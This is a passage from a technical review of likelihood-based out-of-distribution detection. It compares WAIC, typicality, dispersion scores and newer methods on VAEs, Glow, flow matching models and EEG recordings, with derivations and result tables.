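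Entropy and disagreement still reached 82.5 and 80.0 for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, which is odd because they use the same 200 likelihoods as the standard deviation. One possible explanation is that a few of the decoders sampled by SWAG gave clothing extremely low likelihoods. These would greatly increase the standard deviation for clothing but barely affect entropy and disagreement, which depend mainly on the models with the highest likelihoods. They would also lower clothing's mean log-likelihood, and the mean's AUROC was lower with SWAG (25.1) than with the other samplers (40.4). The paper does not list the individual log-likelihoods, so this remains a conjecture.

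With SWAG, the standard deviation had a lower AUROC than the older disagreement score in all four directions. This contradicts Glazunov and Zarras's conclusion that both of their scores achieved state-of-the-art results with every sampler and dataset, although they acknowledge that the scores did worse with SWAG. Entropy was more dependable, with a lowest AUROC of 76.5 in the twelve tests, compared with 19.9 for the standard deviation.

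### A likely misprint in the WAIC formula

The paper prints the WAIC score as

WAIC(x) = E_θ[p(x|θ)] − Var_θ[p(x|θ)]

with likelihoods where Choi and colleagues have log-likelihoods. Taken literally, this is a different score, and it would be nearly useless on color images. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number smaller than about e⁻⁷⁴⁵. The likelihood of a mostly gray color image under the Bernoulli formula is far below that, so a computer would round it to zero under every model.

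On grayscale images the variance term would have no effect, so the printed formula would rank images by their average likelihood. In one of Glazunov's histograms, MNIST digits have log-likelihoods between about −80 and −40 nats under a VAE. If no model gives an image a likelihood above e⁻⁴⁰, the variance of its likelihoods cannot exceed e⁻⁸⁰, which is negligible beside any mean in that range.

That ranking does not fit the published results. The models that assign the highest likelihoods dominate an average of raw likelihoods, so a wide spread raises it. With Bayes by Backprop, digits had the wider spread. The printed formula should therefore make them look even more familiar than the mean log-likelihood does and push the AUROC below 40.4, but the reported figure is 59.5. The ranking would also make it hard to explain why WAIC matches the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods under SWAG.

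The researchers therefore almost certainly computed WAIC from log-likelihoods, so the published comparison applies to the score that Choi and colleagues proposed. Glazunov reprints the formula unchanged in the dissertation, and anyone who implements it as printed will get different results.

### One VAE instead of 200 decoders

The spread of likelihoods across the 200 sampled decoders, which the 2022 paper presents as a measure of uncertainty about the decoder's weights, also includes random estimation error. Each likelihood is estimated from randomly drawn hidden vectors, so two estimates for the same image differ even if the weights are identical.

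Glazunov later separated the effect of differences in weights from the randomness of the likelihood estimates by keeping the weights fixed. He trained a single ordinary VAE, estimated each image's likelihood several times, and treated the estimates as if they came from an ensemble. The table compares the results for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST with those of the 2022 ensemble.

| Score | 200 decoders, Bayes by Backprop | One VAE, repeated estimates |
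|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 40.4 | 46.7 |
| WAIC | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| Disagreement | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| Entropy | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Standard deviation | 99.6 | 99.7 |

All five scores did slightly better without sampling weights. The comparison is not exact, because the dissertation's grayscale models used fully connected layers instead of the convolutional layers used in 2022. But the dissertation also reran the Bayesian version for two of the directions, using 100 sampled models and averaging the results over ten runs. For CIFAR-10→SVHN, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 90.9 with sampled weights and 93.1 with one ordinary VAE. For MNIST→Fashion-MNIST, both versions reached 99.8.

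Glazunov concludes that this kind of detection doesn't need a posterior over the weights. Doing without one would save most of the 2022 method's training time, since training with Bayes by Backprop took nearly five times as long as training an ordinary VAE. The SWAG results also look worse by comparison. On Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, the standard deviation scored 99.7 without weight sampling and 19.9 with SWAG's, although the change of architecture could explain part of that difference.

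To find where the variation comes from, Glazunov split the likelihood estimate into three parts: how well the decoder reconstructs the image from a hidden vector, how probable that vector is under the encoder's distribution, and how probable it is under the prior. For the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, most of the variation came from the decoder's part, which varied more for digits than for clothing. When the encoder produces slightly different hidden vectors for the same digit, the decoder's reconstructions vary widely in how well they fit it, while the fit is more stable for clothing.

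The proposed reason is that unfamiliar images land in "holes" in the latent space, regions where the prior probability is substantial but the encoder places few training images. The 2022 paper left open whether such holes are linked to the spread of the likelihoods. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, pursued this question by forcing the encoder to map all images into a bounded region. They report that unfamiliar images then tended to fall into the gaps between familiar ones. They also stopped using ensembles, which they considered too slow.

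The dissertation's resulting score, the hole indicator, is the standard deviation of log p(x|z) over several latent vectors z proposed for one image. A high value means that the decoder's fit is unstable around that image, but not necessarily that the image lies in a hole, because the formula doesn't measure how many training images are nearby.

The single-VAE result removes the main reason for reading the spread across the sampled decoders of 2022 as uncertainty about the weights, though it does not prove that those decoders contributed nothing. The size of the spread also depends on how many hidden vectors each estimate uses. With more vectors, the estimation error shrinks for every image, and a single VAE's repeated estimates converge on one number.

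Normalizing flows compute exact likelihoods, so there is no estimation error for a dispersion score to pick up. Such a score can work with flows only if the likelihoods from different networks vary more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

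## Retests on flow models from 2019 to 2026

WAIC's perfect AUROC for CIFAR-10→SVHN came from five Glow networks, and the later tests on flow models described below did not reproduce it. Typicality did better in those tests. On single inputs, it mostly beats plain likelihood when likelihood ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and mostly loses otherwise.

### The failed replication on Glow

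Nalisnick and colleagues ran the first retest in 2019. They trained five Glow networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted a histogram of WAIC scores for CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images, which show house numbers. In the matching histogram by Choi and colleagues, the SVHN scores were lower and more scattered than the CIFAR-10 scores. In the retest, the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or lay above them, so a detector that flags low scores could not pick out the SVHN images.

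Choi and colleagues trained their networks with the Adam optimizer and stopped early based on held-out images, while Nalisnick and colleagues used RMSProp for a fixed 100,000 steps. Neither difference affected the result.

The variance penalty for house numbers was evidently too small to outweigh their higher likelihoods. Outweighing them would take a standard deviation of about 48 nats if the variance for CIFAR-10 is negligible. Choi and colleagues' penalty was large enough, although both teams used the same kind of model, the same training images and five networks.

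### Flow matching models

The most detailed retest uses continuous normalizing flows. Such a flow starts from Gaussian noise z and moves it gradually toward an image. A neural network v(x, t) gives the direction and speed of movement at every point x and time t between 0 and 1. Running the same equation backward turns an image into noise, and the log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

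where p₀ is the Gaussian density and x_t is the position at time t. The integral does the job of Glow's volume term, because the divergence ∇·v measures how fast the flow expands space around a point.

Flow matching trains such a network without computing any likelihoods, whereas Glow's training maximizes the likelihood directly. Each flow matching step draws a random noise vector Z, a training image X and a time t, and mixes them into (1 − t)Z + tX. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference X − Z by minimizing the squared error.

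Bomatter and colleagues trained flow matching models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA and tested each on the other two datasets. They shrank the CelebA images to 32 by 32 pixels instead of enlarging the others, because enlarging blurs images and a detector can tell the datasets apart by the blur alone. In earlier work on another detector, this choice had lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 99.9 to 50.2.

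The team trained five networks from different starting weights for WAIC, which added about 400 hours of computing to the roughly 100 that the main experiments needed. The table gives the AUROCs. SITN is the team's own method.

| Training data→OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 33.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 49.6 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 67.1 |
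| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 99.9 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 99.6 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 60.9 | 91.0 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 44.9 | 98.6 |

Typicality and WAIC both beat the likelihood in the two tests with SVHN as the OOD dataset, and both lose to it in the other four. WAIC still ranks the SVHN images as more familiar than the in-distribution images in both of those tests, so its gains are of little use. It loses by more than 20 points in both tests with a model trained on SVHN. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one point either side of these figures, but they account only for the choice of test images, not the variation from training new networks.

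Estimating the entropy from held-out images instead of training images made little difference to the typicality test's performance. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC rose from 79.0 to 80.3 on SVHN and fell from 42.1 to 42.0 on CelebA.

### A rule of thumb for typicality

A simple calculation accounts for most of typicality's gains and losses. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the familiar ones are centered on the training average. Let a be the AUROC of the plain likelihood, written as a fraction. Typicality's AUROC is then

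a² + (1 − a)²

To see why, let D and E be the deviations of a familiar and an unfamiliar image from the training average. The unfamiliar image is more atypical when |E| > |D|, which happens when E − D and E + D have the same sign. Under the assumptions, E − D and E + D are independent and each is negative with probability a, so both are negative with probability a² and both are positive with probability (1 − a)².

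For CIFAR-10→SVHN, where a is 0.105, the formula gives 81.2 and the measured value is 79.0. For SVHN→CIFAR-10, it gives 96.1 and the measured value is 95.4. When a is between 0.5 and 1, the formula gives a value below a, so typicality should perform worse than likelihood whenever likelihood is already better than guessing.

The formula never gives less than 50, so it cannot explain the 42.1 for CIFAR-10→CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues attribute such failures to OOD likelihoods that overlap with the in-distribution likelihoods and are less spread out.

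Typicality's results were similar on damaged photographs. The team applied the CIFAR-10 model to CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption. The average AUROC was 69 for typicality and 59 for the likelihood. Typicality beat the likelihood on only eight of the 19 kinds, but its gains were larger than its losses. It raised the AUROC from 19 to 69 for changed contrast and from 20 to 68 for Gaussian blur, both of which make images smoother or flatter and so raise their likelihood. Its largest losses were about ten points, on frost and spatter, where the likelihood scored 81 and 77.

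### What the variance contributed

Bomatter and colleagues investigated WAIC's poor results by plotting the mean and variance of the ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images. The variances overlapped heavily and were not consistently higher for SVHN. They hypothesize that flow matching produces much more stable likelihoods than the Glow ensemble of Choi and colleagues did, so that networks trained from different starting weights assign similar likelihoods even to unfamiliar images. They cite other recent work on the stability of flow matching, but they did not train a Glow ensemble for comparison. The failed 2019 replication also weakens the contrast between flow matching and Glow, because its ensemble of Glow networks did no better.

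Stability cannot mean that the variance was negligible, because WAIC would then have ranked the images almost exactly as the mean log-likelihood does, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10→SVHN would presumably have been near 10 instead of 33.2. In five of the six tests, WAIC's AUROC is closer to 50 than the likelihood's. A penalty that varies widely between images, but about equally for both datasets, would have this effect. If the penalty carried no information and both it and the log-likelihood were normally distributed, its standard deviation across images would have to be about 2.7 times that of the log-likelihood to move the AUROC from 10.5 to 33.2.

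Networks can assign similar log-likelihoods and still produce such a penalty, because WAIC squares their differences. If the true standard deviation across networks were 40 nats for every image, or about 0.02 bits per dimension, the true variance would be 1,600, but an estimate from five networks would have a standard error of about 1,100. Two images with the same true variance could easily get penalties more than 1,000 nats apart. A larger ensemble would reduce this noise, but the penalty would then be nearly the same for every image, and WAIC would approach the ranking of the mean log-likelihood, which is wrong for house numbers.

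The overlap also suggests that dispersion scores would work poorly on these models. The standard-deviation score ranks images exactly as the variance does, so it would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN poorly. The disagreement and entropy scores might do no better. With five networks and a standard deviation of 40 nats, the highest log-likelihood exceeds the second highest by about 27 nats on average. One network would then take nearly all the weight for most images, in-distribution or not, and both scores would be close to their minimum. These are predictions, because Bomatter and colleagues did not compute any of the three dispersion scores and plotted the variance for only one pair of datasets.

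Their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a single network and no likelihood. It runs the flow backward and checks whether the 3,072 values of the resulting noise vector look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with the Gaussian curve. A second statistic measures how uneven the noise's frequency spectrum is, since any regular pattern concentrates power at a few frequencies. SITN converts each statistic into a percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher of the two. These statistics check far more than the distance from the Gaussian shell, which depends only on the vector's length. SITN had the highest AUROC in five of the six tests, and the likelihood scored 0.3 points higher in the sixth. Its main weakness is images with large, plain backgrounds, including some from CIFAR-10, because the network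 leaves visible patches of the background in the noise.

### Two versions of typicality on two flows

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested typicality on Glow and on ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks whose layers are constrained to stay invertible. They used two versions of the score. The likelihood version is the typicality score used so far. The shell version, | √d − ‖z‖ |, measures how far the latent vector z is from the Gaussian shell. Choi and colleagues had tried this version in 2018. Each table cell gives the AUROC for ResFlow, then for Glow.

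| Training data→OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality, likelihood version | Typicality, shell version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 2.6 / 8.1 | 88.7 / 49.3 | 93.4 / 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 2.8 / 9.4 | 87.8 / 47.6 | 92.3 / 67.8 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 1.6 / 12.9 | 94.9 / 73.0 | 94.1 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 63.5 / 51.4 | 36.3 / 42.8 | 37.8 / 63.0 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 58.2 / 74.1 | 60.8 / 72.4 | 59.7 / 92.5 |
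| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 88.0 / 73.6 | 77.0 / 58.8 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
| MNIST→Fashion-MNIST | 97.9 / 100.0 | 96.9 / 100.0 | 0.6 / 90.4 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.9 | 99.0 / 97.8 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-100 | 99.5 / 99.1 | 98.9 / 98.8 | 98.3 / 97.5 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.8 |

The likelihood version again makes large gains when the OOD images are house numbers. Its only other gain is 2.6 points, with ResFlow on CelebA→CIFAR-10.

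Glow's figures of 49.3 and 47.6 are far below the roughly 85 and 83 that the rule of thumb predicts from its likelihood AUROCs of 8.1 and 9.4. Overfitting is a possible cause. If Glow gives its training images much higher likelihoods than new images from the same dataset, the training average can fall about halfway between the averages for those new images and the house numbers, so both look equally atypical. Kim and Yoon trained Glow for 300 passes through these datasets, compared with 100 for ResFlow, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 50,000 training images each. For CelebA, which is several times larger, Glow's measured value of 73.0 is closer to the predicted 77.5.

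The shell version depends even more on the model. For models trained on MNIST and tested on pictures of clothing, its AUROC was 90.4 out of 100 with Glow but 0.6 with ResFlow, which put almost every clothing picture closer to the theoretical shell than the digits. Like the Glow that Choi and colleagues tested, this ResFlow evidently did not place its training data on the shell.

Kim and Yoon explain the failure of the likelihood through entropy. For training distribution P, OOD distribution Q and model p_θ,

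E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = D_KL(Q‖p_θ) − D_KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

If Q has much lower entropy than P, the right-hand side can be negative, and the unfamiliar images then have the higher average likelihood, even under a model that fits P well. Adding noise to the unfamiliar images raises their entropy. Adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers alone raised the AUROC of Glow's likelihood to nearly 100 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

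In real use, no one can tell the detector which images to add noise to. Kim and Yoon therefore use a network pretrained on ImageNet to measure how similar each test image is to the training images, and add more noise to the less similar ones before computing the likelihood. With ResFlow, this reached an AUROC of 99.2 for CIFAR-10→SVHN. But the similarity alone reached 99.5, and it matched or beat the full method in nine of the ten tests. Feeding the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, reached 99.4. Most of the detection therefore comes from the pretrained network, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method outperforms similarity alone.

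They also tried to show that the flow contributes to detection. They replaced the similarity with random numbers that separate the two datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 76, and the full method then reached 81.6 for SVHN→CIFAR-10. The plain likelihood had reached 99.7 on this pair without any added noise, so the noise made detection worse here.

### Brain recordings

The same problem appears outside photography. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained two flow matching models on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Each input was a two-second segment from 19 channels. They trained one model on TUAB, which contains hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people, and the other on CAUEEG, which contains recordings from 1,122 people at another hospital.

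The OOD inputs were copies of the test recordings, altered to imitate plausible mistakes. A wrong sampling rate makes the model's input smoother. Shuffled channels imitate electrodes plugged into the wrong sockets. Re-referencing changes the electrode against which the equipment measures voltages, and filters remove slow or fast activity. The table gives AUROCs for some of the 15 alterations, first for TUAB and then for CAUEEG.

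| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 36.9 / 28.6 | 55.9 / 58.7 |
| Sampling rate 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 14.3 / 5.6 | 81.6 / 90.6 |
| Fast activity above 15 Hz removed | 1.6 / 0.7 | 97.5 / 98.9 |
| Slow activity below 8 Hz removed | 36.7 / 29.1 | 54.6 / 58.9 |
| 10% of channels shuffled | 60.7 / 62.2 | 52.1 / 55.2 |
| All channels shuffled | 82.3 / 87.9 | 72.6 / 81.9 |
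| Re-referenced to the top of the head | 95.0 / 99.2 | 93.7 / 99.1 |

In the 30 comparisons across the two datasets, typicality has a higher AUROC than the likelihood in all 18 where the likelihood's AUROC is below 50, and a lower one in all 12 where it is above 50. The rule of thumb is always within about six points of the measured value, and usually much closer. Typicality therefore does little here beyond treating high and low likelihoods alike.

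This makes the typicality test a reasonable choice when it is unclear whether a fault will smooth or disturb the signal. The test still misses mild faults, because a small shift in likelihood in either direction leaves most segments near the average. With two channels swapped, its AUROC on TUAB was 52.1, compared with 75.4 for SITN. Bomatter and Gouk also tested density-of-states estimation, which combines typicality-like measurements of several statistics.

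Completely flat segments, the EEG counterpart of a uniformly gray image, had the highest likelihoods. Enlarging the training set from 125 segments made the likelihood worse at detecting recordings with the wrong sampling rate, while detection generally improved for the other scores.

These errors matter for diagnosis. A classifier that labels TUAB recordings as normal or abnormal was 80.5% accurate on unaltered segments, but only 67.5% accurate on a mixture of unaltered segments and copies with a sampling rate of 200 Hz. Rejecting segments with SITN, at a threshold chosen to reject about 1% of familiar ones, restored accuracy on the remaining segments to 80.7%.

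### The argument that WAIC should improve on the likelihood

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, reach a more favorable view of WAIC. They ask whether a score does at least as well as the plain likelihood on every pair of datasets, including the pairs where the likelihood already works. They measure a score by its gap, the average for familiar images minus the average for unfamiliar ones, and its advantage is its gap minus the gap of one model's log-likelihood. For WAIC, the advantage is

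{ E_OOD[V(x)] − E_ID[V(x)] } + { E_ID[m(x) − ℓ(x)] − E_OOD[m(x) − ℓ(x)] }

where V(x) and m(x) are the variance and mean of the log-likelihoods across the ensemble, and ℓ(x) is the log-likelihood under the single model used for comparison.

Li and colleagues argue that the first bracket should be positive, since models fitted to the same data should agree more on familiar images, though they concede that this is hard to prove. The second bracket is zero if the single model's log-likelihood equals the ensemble mean. They suggest that a very large ensemble would make it possible to choose such a model, and that WAIC would then improve on the likelihood. They say this isn't guaranteed with only five models.

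The main obstacle for WAIC is its assumption that models disagree more about unfamiliar images, not the size of the ensemble. If the comparison model is a random member of the ensemble, its log-likelihood equals the ensemble mean on average, whether the ensemble has five members or 5,000. The second bracket then averages to zero, so WAIC's average advantage is the first bracket, the difference in variance. The flow matching models showed no consistent difference in variance on SVHN. In the first version of the WAIC paper, VAEs trained on clothing disagreed more about clothing than about random noise.

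Even a positive advantage does not guarantee better detection, because a gap between averages is weak evidence of how a score ranks individual images. Suppose every familiar image has a mean log-likelihood of −6,000 and a variance of 500, and every unfamiliar image has a mean of −6,100. The likelihood separates them perfectly, with a gap of 100. Suppose also that the variance is 100 for 90% of the unfamiliar images and 10,000 for the rest. Their average variance is then 1,090, so WAIC's gap is 690. But WAIC scores the familiar images at −6,500 and most of the unfamiliar ones at −6,200, so its AUROC is only 10.

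The paper's own experiments, which used VAEs rather than flows, also do not show that WAIC generally improves on likelihood. The table gives AUROCs for one VAE's likelihood, then for WAIC from five VAEs. The middle column uses the first dataset of each pair for training, and the last column uses the second.

| Datasets | Trained on the first | Trained on the second |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 24.9 / 94.3 | 99.9 / 96.9 |
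| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 7.7 / 65.9 | 99.9 / 91.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 23.5 / 86.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 27.8 / 45.5 | 57.2 / 54.5 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-100 | 33.1 / 45.7 | 58.2 / 52.8 |

WAIC fails the standard that Li and colleagues set. It beat the likelihood in all five tests where the likelihood scored below 50, but in the other five it lost four times and tied once.

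The 94.3 for CIFAR-10→SVHN is still far above the 33.2 from flow matching models and the 61.2 that Glazunov and Zarras got from a VAE with Bayes by Backprop. The pixel model may explain part of the difference between the VAEs. Li and colleagues used a mixture of logistic distributions over the possible pixel values, which, unlike the Bernoulli formula, does not penalize gray pixels. Estimation error in the VAEs' likelihoods may also have added to the variance that WAIC uses.

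## How each score orders single images

Simple arithmetic reproduces much of the pattern in the experiments. The illustrative calculations here use mostly invented numbers and assume that log-likelihoods follow normal distributions, which is only roughly true of real ones.

### Flagging one side or both

A likelihood threshold flags only images with unusually low likelihoods, while a typicality test also flags those with unusually high ones. Bomatter and colleagues therefore describe typicality as "essentially a two-sided thresholding of the likelihood". Flagging high likelihoods makes detection worse whenever OOD images have lower likelihoods than in-distribution images, as one would expect them to.

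To put a number on that cost, measure each log-likelihood by its distance from the training average, in standard deviations of the familiar images. Suppose the unfamiliar images have the same spread but average δ lower. The difference between a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one then has mean δ and standard deviation √2. With c = δ/√2, the likelihood's AUROC is Φ(c), the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. By the rule of thumb from the flow models, typicality's AUROC is

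Φ(c)² + (1 − Φ(c))²

| Shift δ | Likelihood, OOD images lower | Likelihood, OOD images higher | Typicality, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 36 | 54 |
| 1 | 76 | 24 | 64 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 86 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 97 |

Typicality performs 12 points worse than the likelihood when the shift is one standard deviation in the expected direction, and 40 points better when the shift is in the opposite direction.

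If a is the likelihood's AUROC as a fraction, typicality's AUROC is lower by (1 − a)(2a − 1). This loss is at most 12.5 points, when the likelihood scores 75. The largest measured losses on damaged photographs were about ten points, where the likelihood scored 77 and 81. The possible gain is much larger, approaching 100 points as a approaches zero. Typicality is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know whether unfamiliar inputs will have higher or lower likelihoods, but someone who knows they will be lower is better off using the likelihood itself.

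The difference also shows at a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector may flag 5% of familiar images. If unfamiliar images are shifted downward by one standard deviation, a one-sided threshold flags 26% of them and a two-sided threshold flags 17%. If they are shifted upward by the same amount, the one-sided threshold flags 0.4% and the two-sided threshold still flags 17%. Neither threshold is much use on its own for a shift of this size.

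### When the spreads differ

Now suppose that both kinds of image have the same average log-likelihood, but the unfamiliar images have r times the standard deviation of the familiar ones. The likelihood's AUROC is 50 for any r. Typicality's is

(2/π) · arctan(r)

To derive this, we can write the familiar image's deviation as X and the unfamiliar image's as rY, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so its angle from the Y axis is uniformly distributed between 0 and π/2. The unfamiliar image is more atypical when |X| < r|Y|, which means that this angle is less than arctan(r). The probability is therefore arctan(r) divided by π/2.

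If r is 0.5, the AUROC is about 30, and if r is 2, it is about 70. Typicality can therefore do worse than chance when the likelihood performs at chance. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 42.1 for typicality on CIFAR-10→CelebA, where the likelihood scored 49.6. An r of about 0.78 would produce that result.

A narrow spread causes a different problem when the averages differ. If the unfamiliar images average 1.4 standard deviations above the training average and have half the spread of the familiar ones, the likelihood has an AUROC of 10.5 and typicality has one of 79, almost exactly the measured results for CIFAR-10→SVHN. Despite this AUROC, a typicality threshold that flags 1% of familiar images catches only 0.9% of unfamiliar ones, which is no better than flagging images at random. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar images catches 13% of unfamiliar ones. Detection is this poor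 because the wider distribution, here the familiar one, always has more images far from the average than the narrower one.

Bomatter and colleagues displayed the 150 images with the highest typicality scores for CIFAR-10→SVHN, and most were simple CIFAR-10 photographs, which the detector should have accepted. CIFAR-10 contained both the most likely and the least likely images in the test, and all 150 images with the lowest likelihoods came from it. An operator who inspected only the most suspicious images would have seen few SVHN house numbers, whether the images were ranked by typicality or likelihood.

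### Why batches help, and when they do not

Averaging the log-likelihoods of M independent images leaves the shift unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √M. The shift is then √M times larger relative to the standard deviation, so c√M replaces c in the formulas. For a shift of one single-image standard deviation, typicality has an AUROC of 64 for single images, 73 for pairs, 86 for batches of four and 97.5 for batches of ten.

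Batching images doesn't change the AUROC if the two distributions have the same mean. Averaging over a batch narrows both distributions by the same factor, so the ratio of their widths, r, stays the same. With r = 0.5, the AUROC is about 30 whether the batch has one image or a thousand.

Larger batches make matters worse if the familiar test images are themselves off center, as they are when a model has overfitted its training data. Let the familiar images average b standard deviations away from the training average and the unfamiliar ones e, with equal spreads. The AUROC is then

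Φ(u)Φ(v) + (1 − Φ(u))(1 − Φ(v)), where u = (e − b)/√2 and v = (e + b)/√2

If e = −b, then v is zero and the AUROC is 50, no matter how well the likelihood separates the two kinds of image. Overfitting may have brought Kim and Yoon's Glow close to this case.

If e = 0, the unfamiliar images are exactly at the training average. With b = 1.13, the AUROC is 33 for single images, 7.2 for batches of five and 1.2 for batches of ten. Zhang and colleagues measured 7.2 and 1.7 for CelebA→CIFAR-10 with batches of five and ten, so an offset of this size would be enough to explain their result.

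### The exchange rate inside WAIC

In WAIC, one extra nat of mean cancels one extra squared nat of variance. Take two images:

| Image | Mean log-likelihood | Standard deviation | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,000 | 1 | −1,001 |
| B | −990 | 3 | −999 |
| B, with more disagreement | −990 | 5 | −1,015 |

The standard deviation across the networks is three times as large for B as for A, but B still has the higher score and is ranked as more familiar. If B's standard deviation rises from 3 to 5 nats, A has the higher score. The two scores are equal when B's standard deviation is √11, or about 3.3 nats.

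The penalty is the square of the standard deviation, so an increase in standard deviation from 1 to 2 adds 3 nats to an image's penalty, while an increase from 100 to 101 adds 201.

WAIC's performance depends on how widely the ensemble's mean log-likelihood and its variance are each spread across images. Suppose the mean ranks images wrongly, with familiar images averaging one standard deviation below unfamiliar ones (AUROC 24), while the variance ranks them correctly, with unfamiliar images averaging two standard deviations higher (AUROC 92). Suppose also that the two are independent across images. If they have equal spread, WAIC has an AUROC of 69. If the variance has three times the spread of the mean, the AUROC is 87. If the mean has three times the spread of the variance, it is 41, far below what the variance achieves alone. Glazunov and Zarras seem to have observed both extremes, with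 WAIC performing much like the mean for two samplers and matching the variance for SWAG on grayscale images.

### WAIC depends on the units

A mean in nats and a variance in squared nats do not change in step when the units change. Multiply every log-likelihood by a constant k. The mean becomes k times as large and the variance k² times as large, so

WAIC = k · (mean − k · variance)

Of the two k's, only the one inside the brackets affects the order of the images, because it sets how heavily the variance counts.

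Changing the unit from nats to bits is enough to reverse a decision, even with the same networks and images. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In bits, image A scores −1,444.8 and image B, with its original standard deviation of 3 nats, scores −1,447.0. B is therefore more suspicious than A, the opposite of their order in nats.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of pixel values has a much larger effect. For a color image with 3,072 values, using nats per value gives the variance a weight of 1/3,072, so B would need a standard deviation of about 175 nats to look less familiar than A. In bits per dimension, the unit papers usually use to report how well a flow fits, the weight is about 1/2,129. Glow gives house numbers a 2,290-nat advantage over CIFAR-10 test images. To outweigh it, the house numbers' standard deviation across networks would have to be about 2,200 nats, compared with 48 when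 the log-likelihood is not divided. In practice, WAIC computed from bits per dimension would rank images by their mean log-likelihood.

Resolution similarly affects the balance between the mean and the variance. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, and if the difference between two images' mean log-likelihoods grows in proportion, it quadruples too. If the networks' disagreements are all in the same direction across the image, the variance grows sixteenfold, so it counts for four times as much relative to the mean. If the disagreements are independent from one value to the next, the variance only quadruples and the balance doesn't change.

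Watanabe's criterion uses natural logarithms of the whole image's likelihood, which fixes the weight on the variance at one. Choi and colleagues used the score with variances too large for its approximation to hold, so in their case a weight of one is a convention. One could tune the weight instead, but only with examples of unfamiliar images.

The other scores do not have this problem. Multiplying all log-likelihoods by the same positive constant does not change the order of images under the likelihood, typicality or the standard deviation. The disagreement and entropy scores use the likelihoods themselves, so the unit of the logarithm does not affect them if the log-likelihoods are converted back correctly. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 does not change the order under any score, including WAIC, because it adds the same constant to every image's log-likelihood.

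### Disagreement and entropy as effective numbers

The disagreement and entropy scores both estimate how many models effectively share the weight for an image. According to *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026), the disagreement score is the average number of random pairs of models we must draw until both models in a pair are the same. Each model is drawn with replacement, with a probability equal to its normalized likelihood. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, relate the score to the straight-line distance between the actual weights and equal weights, with the score falling as that distance grows.

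The exponential of the entropy, known as the perplexity, is another effective number with the same range.

For normally distributed log-likelihoods, one can work out how quickly the two scores fall as the spread grows. Let M models give an image log-likelihoods with mean μ and variance σ². The likelihoods then follow a log-normal distribution, and for large M:

1. The average likelihood is about exp(μ + σ²/2), so the sum over the models is about M · exp(μ + σ²/2).
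2. The average squared likelihood is about exp(2μ + 2σ²), so the sum of squares is about M · exp(2μ + 2σ²).
3. The sum of squared weights is the second sum divided by the square of the first, or exp(σ²)/M. Its reciprocal is the disagreement score, M · exp(−σ²).
4. The entropy equals the logarithm of the first sum minus the weighted average of the log-likelihoods. Weighting a normal distribution by the likelihood moves its mean up by σ², so the entropy is (log M + μ + σ²/2) − (μ + σ²), or log M − σ²/2.

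Neither result depends on the mean μ, and both scores fall steadily as σ rises. As long as the approximations hold, the disagreement score, the entropy score and the standard deviation therefore put images in the same order, so switching between them would not improve a detector.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) treats these two effective numbers as members of one family, which also includes the reciprocal of the largest weight. The perplexity has order 1, the disagreement score has order 2, and the reciprocal of the largest weight has order infinity. The same calculation for a finite order α gives M · exp(−ασ²/2), so an effective number of higher order approaches its minimum at a smaller σ.

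### Where the two scores run out of room

With 200 models, the approximations give these values:

| Standard deviation σ, in nats | M · exp(−σ²) | log M − σ²/2 |
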